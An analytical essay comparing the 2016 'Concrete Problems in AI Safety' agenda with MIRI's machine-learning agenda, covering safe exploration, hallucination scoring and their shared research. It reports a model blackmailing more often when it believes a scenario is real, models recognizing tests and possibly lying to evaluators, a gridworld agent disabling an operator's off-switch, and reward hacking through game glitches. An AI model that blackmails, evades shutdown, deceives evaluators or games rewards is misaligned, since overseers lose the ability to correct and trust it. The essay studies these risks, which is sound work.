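Safe exploration is the only problem in "Concrete Problems" that has no counterpart in MIRI's chart of the agendas. An agent explores when it takes an action that doesn't look best on current information to find out what happens. Amodei and colleagues say this is dangerous because the agent doesn't understand the consequences well, and common methods do nothing to avoid the danger. One of them, epsilon-greedy, sometimes picks an action at random. If a robot does this on 1% of its steps, and one of its 50 possible actions is to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, it will put the mop in the outlet about once in 5,000 steps.

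Another method, R-max, has the agent assume the best about actions it hasn't tried, and KWIK learning grew out of it. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that travels repeatedly across a network of roads with unknown costs. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. An agent that fitted one plausible set of costs to this trip would estimate that the top route costs 14 and take the middle one forever. A KWIK learner recognizes that the trip doesn't determine the cost of one road on the top route. It provisionally assumes that the road is free, tries it, and finds that the top route costs 12.

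The navigating agent heads for whatever it doesn't know, while the robot with the cupboards stops and asks. Both have detected that they lack information, and the sensible response depends on how bad the unknown could be, since a bad road wastes a trip but a bad chemical reaction could kill someone.

Safe exploration, as "Concrete Problems" defines it, presupposes a learner that doesn't yet understand what its actions do, since a robot that knew a wet mop was dangerous near an electrical outlet would keep it away. The paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs very little prior knowledge to choose a book about tigers over buying a tiger. A smarter-than-human system would presumably already have that kind of knowledge, which may be why MIRI didn't make exploration a topic.

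But more knowledge doesn't remove the problem. An experiment is worth doing only if nobody knows the result, and the system in MIRI's Parkinson's example would run many experiments. Sophisticated exploration could also be worse than random exploration, because Amodei and colleagues expect an agent that follows a coherent bad policy for a long time to do more harm than one that makes isolated random errors. And MIRI's guarantee applies only "after a certain period", which excludes the learning period, when most exploration accidents would happen. Taylor herself gave safe exploration as an example of a problem that arises all the time in current systems and is likely to apply to more capable ones.

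The remedies in "Concrete Problems" need different kinds of advance knowledge:

- **Hard-coded rules** work when designers can list everything that might go wrong. A robot helicopter can have a rule to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but nobody could list every failure for an agent that runs a power grid.
- **Bounded exploration** requires a region in which even the worst action is recoverable, such as the air well above the ground for a quadcopter.
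- **Trusted policy oversight** needs a model of the environment and a policy that can rescue the agent. The helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull it out in time.
- **Simulation and human demonstrations** reduce how much exploring the agent has to do in the real world.
- **Human oversight** requires an agent that can tell which of its untried actions are risky enough to ask about.

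The last remedy is close to KWIK learning, applied to actions instead of classifications. It works only if the person knows the answer, as in the cupboard example. An agent that is the first to try something can find out the answer only by acting, as the agent on the road network did. MIRI's topic doesn't cover that case, although the published version of Taylor's talk points to later work with Ryan Carey on learners that choose among options when some could be catastrophic.

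### Why language models guess

Language models now show both halves of the problem on a large scale. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Distributional shift also causes errors, but it isn't the main cause in their account. The second part explains why later training doesn't fix the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.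 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. "I don't know" scores zero, so it becomes the best choice whenever the model's confidence is below t:

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a mistake | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
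|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −1 |
| 99% | 99 | −19 |

As t approaches 100%, the penalty grows without limit. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) likewise treats KWIK as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and abstaining a finite one, provided the learner sees the right answer in every round. The standards in the two agendas therefore lie on one scale, which measures how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A high target suits a system that could damage the biosphere, but a chatbot with a target of 99.9% would answer very few questions. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could avoid all errors by always saying "I don't know".

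Better scoring will help only if models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Some evidence suggests they can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning they are right about as often as their confidence implies. *KnowRL* (2025) cautions that a calibrated model may still be inconsistent about what it knows, and treats self-knowledge as a separate problem that needs its own training.

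### Systems that recognize a test

Operators usually test a system before they rely on it, so the tests correspond to p₀ and real use corresponds to p*. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system would notice the difference between the two and alert someone. A system with evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognize when people are testing it, may notice the difference and behave better during the test instead of alerting anyone.

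Suppose a model recognized 95% of its tests and otherwise behaved as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's extreme blackmail scenario, blackmailing 55% of the time when it thought the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it thought it was a test. It would blackmail in about 9% of tests. If it met the same situation in use and took it for real 95% of the time, it would blackmail in about 53% of cases. Evaluators could correct for this by giving the runs that the model believed were real a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, but only if they knew which runs those were. Anthropic knew because the model had to say whether it thought the scenario was real, and a model that wanted to mislead its evaluators could lie.

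KWIK learning wouldn't help here. It flags cases where the surviving hypotheses disagree, and a model that recognizes a test may be quite certain about its situation and what to do.

Neither agenda lists evaluation awareness as a problem, though "Concrete Problems" comes close when it warns that a capable agent could see through a trip wire. MIRI's test applies to evaluation awareness too. If an evaluation gives the right result only because the system doesn't know it is being evaluated, the result depends on the system not knowing something it could discover, and it becomes less reliable as systems improve. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable system may still recognize them, just as it may find a way to fool better sensors.

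## Why the two problem lists looked alike

When MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in July 2016, it published a chart that matched the new topics with those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and in its own older agenda on agent foundations. The table below rearranges that chart. An equals sign marks two names for the same concept, and a tilde (~) marks a similarity, which MIRI warned was "sometimes very rough".

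| MIRI's machine learning agenda | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Agent foundations agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizable environmental goals | ~ Avoiding reward hacking | ~ Realistic world-models |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | ~ Robustness to distributional change | = Ambiguity identification |
| Informed oversight | ~ Scalable oversight | – |
| Impact measures | ~ Avoiding negative side effects | = Domesticity |
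| Robust human imitation | – | – |
| Conservative concepts | – | – |
| Mild optimization | – | – |
| Averting instrumental incentives | – | – |
| – | Safe exploration | – |

MIRI's chart links four of its eight topics to four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems". MIRI marked each of these links with a tilde and used the equals sign only between its own two agendas. In the full report, Taylor and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems" under the same four topics and no others.

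MIRI also sorted the topics under two headings. It put reward hacking under "high reliability", together with theoretical work on how an agent should model the world, and put everything else on the two 2016 lists under "error tolerance". Amodei and colleagues had grouped reward hacking with side effects, as two ways of ending up with the wrong objective function. The two groups agreed that these problems existed but explained them differently.

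### What the unmatched topics reveal

Conservative concepts, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives matter most when a system searches hard for ways to reach its goal or understands people well enough to work around them. Robust human imitation is a way to avoid giving such a system its own goal. Safe exploration, the one problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that is missing from MIRI's list, concerns a learner that doesn't yet know what its actions do. One would expect these differences if MIRI was worried about stronger systems than Amodei and colleagues were.

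A difference in research taste would produce much the same pattern. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, and Taylor and colleagues say they spent less time on areas where they could build on existing research programmes. Taylor and colleagues might therefore have left out safe exploration even if they feared the same accidents. They also describe mild optimization as a "wide-open field of study", which would have put off anyone looking for problems ready for experiments.

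It helps to look at what "Concrete Problems" does with the ideas behind MIRI's four unmatched topics, because all four appear in it in smaller roles:

| MIRI's topic | Related idea in "Concrete Problems" | What the idea is for |
|---|---|---|
| Robust human imitation | Learning from expert demonstrations | Avoiding dangerous exploration |
| Conservative concepts | Training reward functions to resist misleading inputs | Preventing reward hacking |
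| Mild optimization | Reward capping | Preventing reward hacking |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A cooperative game between a person and an agent | Avoiding side effects, and possibly keeping shutdown available |

The two groups even cited some of the same research, including a 2016 method by Finn, Levine and Abbeel for working out what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. Amodei and colleagues took it as a sign that a small set of demonstrations might reduce the need for exploration. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged its good results on robots, but warned that such methods may not scale safely because they assume that the demonstrator is pursuing a reward function, whereas real people are often irrational or ill-informed.

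The groups also differed over misleading inputs like the altered panda photograph. Amodei and colleagues suggested training on such examples as a partial remedy. Taylor and colleagues replied, in effect, that other examples would still fool a model trained this way. In both cases, Taylor and colleagues expected more of a solution because their test for much more capable systems required it. The missing topics therefore reflect less what each group had noticed than which ideas it thought deserved a research programme.

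### How the overlap could hide a disagreement

Paul Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and supplied many of the initial ideas for MIRI's agenda, so the two lists would probably have overlapped whatever the other researchers in the two groups believed. But in an October 2016 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI 2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a correct, principled theory of how the system reasons. According to Soares, both men saw this as a central reason why they worked on different projects.

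Soares also said that the machine learning agenda came from new researchers with their own perspectives, and that MIRI's older priorities were largely unchanged. So the MIRI list that most resembled "Concrete Problems" owed the most to Christiano and the least to Soares. Yudkowsky co-wrote it, though, so MIRI's newer and older researchers weren't cleanly divided.

The two groups also used some of the same words differently, including "oversight" (see the section on human oversight), "safety" and "alignment". Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defines alignment as the problem of developing "sufficiently advanced" machine intelligences so that running them has good outcomes. He objects to "AI safety" because it understates how much alignment should be part of building the system, and notes that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down. Amodei and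 colleagues used "AI safety" to mean reducing accidents in machine learning systems of any strength.

The word "genie" also stood for both MIRI's proposed solution and the failure that Amodei wanted to prevent. Taylor, following Bostrom, used it for the task-directed systems that MIRI hoped to build. In the interview that Conn published, Seth Baum compared a cleaning robot that follows its instructions too literally to the genie in the old stories, who grants exactly the wish you made even if you don't like the result. Amodei agreed that it was "like this Genie problem".

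Toy examples hid even more, because most of them work for systems at any level of capability. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk about advanced AI, the main example is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. A broom that keeps pouring after the cauldron is full only needs a bad stopping rule, but one that locks the door so that nobody can interrupt it has to predict what people will do. Two listeners could therefore both accept the broom as a fair picture of the danger while imagining systems with very different capabilities.

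The cleaning robot example is just as flexible. Amodei told Baum that he was "pretty optimistic" about teaching a real cleaning robot what to throw away, and that the example was more of a parable about how subtle human preferences can be.

Both groups also mention learning systems that exploit glitches in video games, but either group could accept this example without accepting the other's conclusion. Amodei and colleagues use it to show that reward hacking already happens. Taylor and colleagues use it to argue that a more capable system can be less likely to win in the sense its programmers care about, because it is better at finding loopholes.

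Taylor and colleagues' own comparison didn't make the difference between the lists clear. They wrote that their approach differed from that of Amodei and colleagues "mainly in focusing on broader and less well-explored topics". The sentence doesn't mention capability, although two pages earlier they had required solutions to work on far more capable systems. It also omits the scenario that had produced MIRI's topics. In the October session, Taylor explained that her team had asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble modern machine learning. She added that the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

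Readers with opposite views could therefore welcome the same list, since accepting it didn't require them to agree about superintelligence. Amodei told Baum that even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly argued against long-term worries, had praised "Concrete Problems" in the press. MIRI, which almost certainly disagreed with Etzioni about superintelligence, praised it too.

### The case for a division of labour

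The other explanation, which MIRI's announcement supports, is that both groups were worried about the same future but started with different problems. MIRI wrote that the guiding principle of the Concrete Problems agenda was to start with the long-term problems "most applicable to systems today", since researchers could connect those to existing work most easily. The agent foundations agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, because those would probably need the most work and were the most likely to change researchers' understanding of the whole subject.

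MIRI wrote both principles, however, and neither describes Taylor's agenda. MIRI placed that one in between, as less focused on present-day systems than "Concrete Problems" and closer to machine learning than agent foundations. Amodei and colleagues didn't say that they had picked their problems from a long-term list. Several of the best-known descriptions of the two agendas are one side's account of the other:

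| Description | Who gave it | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the long-term problems "most applicable to systems today" | MIRI | Amodei and colleagues |
| Has studied safety "at a more philosophical level" | Amodei and colleagues | MIRI's earlier work |
| Likely to be useful against risks "both short- and long-term" | Amodei and colleagues | Themselves |
| Chose "broader and less well-explored topics" | Taylor and colleagues | Themselves |
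| Differs from long-term safety researchers in a "more tactical" way | Amodei, in Conn | Himself |

Amodei's remark is the best evidence for a shared concern, because he was describing his own view. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if the problems in his own paper arose in an extremely powerful system. Taylor's slides, which MIRI published in August, say that different agendas often have similar problems "but framed differently". They also say that different goals and ways of looking at AI safety motivate those problems, so the same slide could also support the view that the threat models differed.

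The October session shows that MIRI chose its work partly by looking at what others were doing. Rob Bensinger said OpenAI was better placed than MIRI to spread basic ideas such as the seriousness of long-run risk, which made MIRI more confident about scaling back its own outreach. He also said growing interest among researchers at OpenAI and Google had made it more valuable to build bridges to machine learning, and that this was one reason for the new agenda. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, said he would consider MIRI much less crucial if universities and companies were already doing all the important safety research.

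Taylor's description of MIRI's method also fits. She said that most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, while MIRI asks "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" That question assumes a very capable system, and a researcher can adopt the assumption for the work without thinking that such a system is the only danger.

The wording of a 2016 paper may also be a poor guide to what its writers feared. Research relevant to catastrophic risk is usually relevant to smaller accidents too, and researchers had good reason to use the smaller ones as examples. Soares said that a number of AI researchers, some quite prominent, had told him they had largely agreed with concerns about AI safety for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He thought "Concrete Problems" was perhaps the turning point. If he was right, people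 could have written about broken vases while worrying about much worse accidents. But Soares was repeating what unnamed people had told him, and he didn't say that Amodei and colleagues were among them.

Dividing the work between the two agendas would succeed only if the results could be combined. Some of the remedies in "Concrete Problems", such as blinding an agent to how its reward works, depend on the agent's ignorance and so fail MIRI's test. Work on them might still teach researchers something, but MIRI couldn't have used the results without changes.

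### What happened next

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) combined the two approaches. In it, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented very simple environments for testing reinforcement learning agents, in which an agent moves around a small grid of squares. Amodei and colleagues had asked for toy environments of this kind, but the DeepMind researchers chose the challenges "with the safety of very powerful artificial agents" in mind, and gave AGI as an example. They described the grids as minimal checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

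*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes how two of the grids work. In one, a box blocks the direct path to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. The agent sees a reward of 45 for the direct route and 43 for the longer one. A hidden score that also counts the damage is 35 for the direct route and 43 for the longer one. This is a clear example of the side-effects problem from "Concrete Problems", because the agent gains 2 points of visible reward by doing damage that the hidden score penalizes by 10.

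The other grid comes from MIRI's side of the chart. One square has a 50% chance of freezing the agent, which stands for an operator switching it off. A button elsewhere disables the freezing. If nothing interrupts the agent, it scores 42 by going straight to the goal and 38 by taking a detour to press the button. If a frozen agent scores nothing, going straight to the goal is worth only 21 on average, so an agent that maximizes its average score will press the button. The same is true whenever the chance of being frozen is above about 10%.

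An agent can learn to press the button by trial and error, without any idea that a person might want to stop it. The grid therefore tests for the behaviour that worried MIRI, but in a system that lacks the reasoning MIRI was also worried about. Calling the grids minimal checks was about right, because an agent that fails has a real defect, but one that passes may just be too simple to have the problem in its more serious form.

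The grids soon became ordinary test environments. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them beside Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach a goal without crashing into unsafe areas. The 2026 paper still uses five of the grids and adds text versions of the same problems, set in office tasks such as moving a database. This supports the claim that the same work can be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. It also shows that researchers can easily adopt a method without sharing the fear that inspired it.

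Christiano's work after the summer of 2016 is evidence against dividing the two groups of co-authors by their assumptions about future AI. Late that year, within months of the publication of "Concrete Problems", which he co-wrote, he argued that people might build what he called "prosaic" AGI, using methods like the existing ones and without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought that nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it wouldn't necessarily make the problem easier. He urged researchers to prepare for this scenario, which is very close to the one behind Taylor's MIRI agenda.

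Christiano still disagreed with MIRI, and Taylor described the dispute in 2017. By her account, he wanted to work on aligning "messy" AGI, the kind that an automatic search such as gradient descent might find. The other side wanted to develop "principled" AGI, built on theories similar to Bayesian probability. She attributed that position to Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, not to everyone at MIRI. Both sides were thinking about AGI whose goals might be wrong, so they shared much of a threat model. Their strategies differed because they disagreed about how hard a messy system would be to align.

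AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview, shows that this disagreement was large. Christiano thought that AI resembling current systems would be easier to align than MIRI believed. He also thought that any given problem was unlikely to reduce the expected value of the future by as much as 10%. In his view there were several "saving throws", so if one thing turned out badly, another could still prevent a catastrophe.

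He also defined success differently. In his account, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create unaligned intelligences, whereas he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. MIRI might not accept that summary of its view. If it is roughly accurate, though, the two sides disagreed about when advanced AI leads to disaster, which is part of a threat model.

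MIRI's machine learning agenda was short-lived as a distinct programme. In October 2016 MIRI still hoped its next couple of hires would work on it. Taylor, who led that work, left in 2017. In late 2018 MIRI announced it would keep most of its new research private by default, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the 2016 list MIRI kept working on. Taylor's departure is weak evidence about threat models, since people change jobs for many reasons, but it fits Soares's description of the agenda as the product of particular researchers' perspectives.

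In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky, Christiano and others debated publicly and at length how difficult alignment would be, without settling the question. By then Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and moved to the Alignment Research Center. Introducing him in an interview, Filan (2021) said he was developing ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests there.
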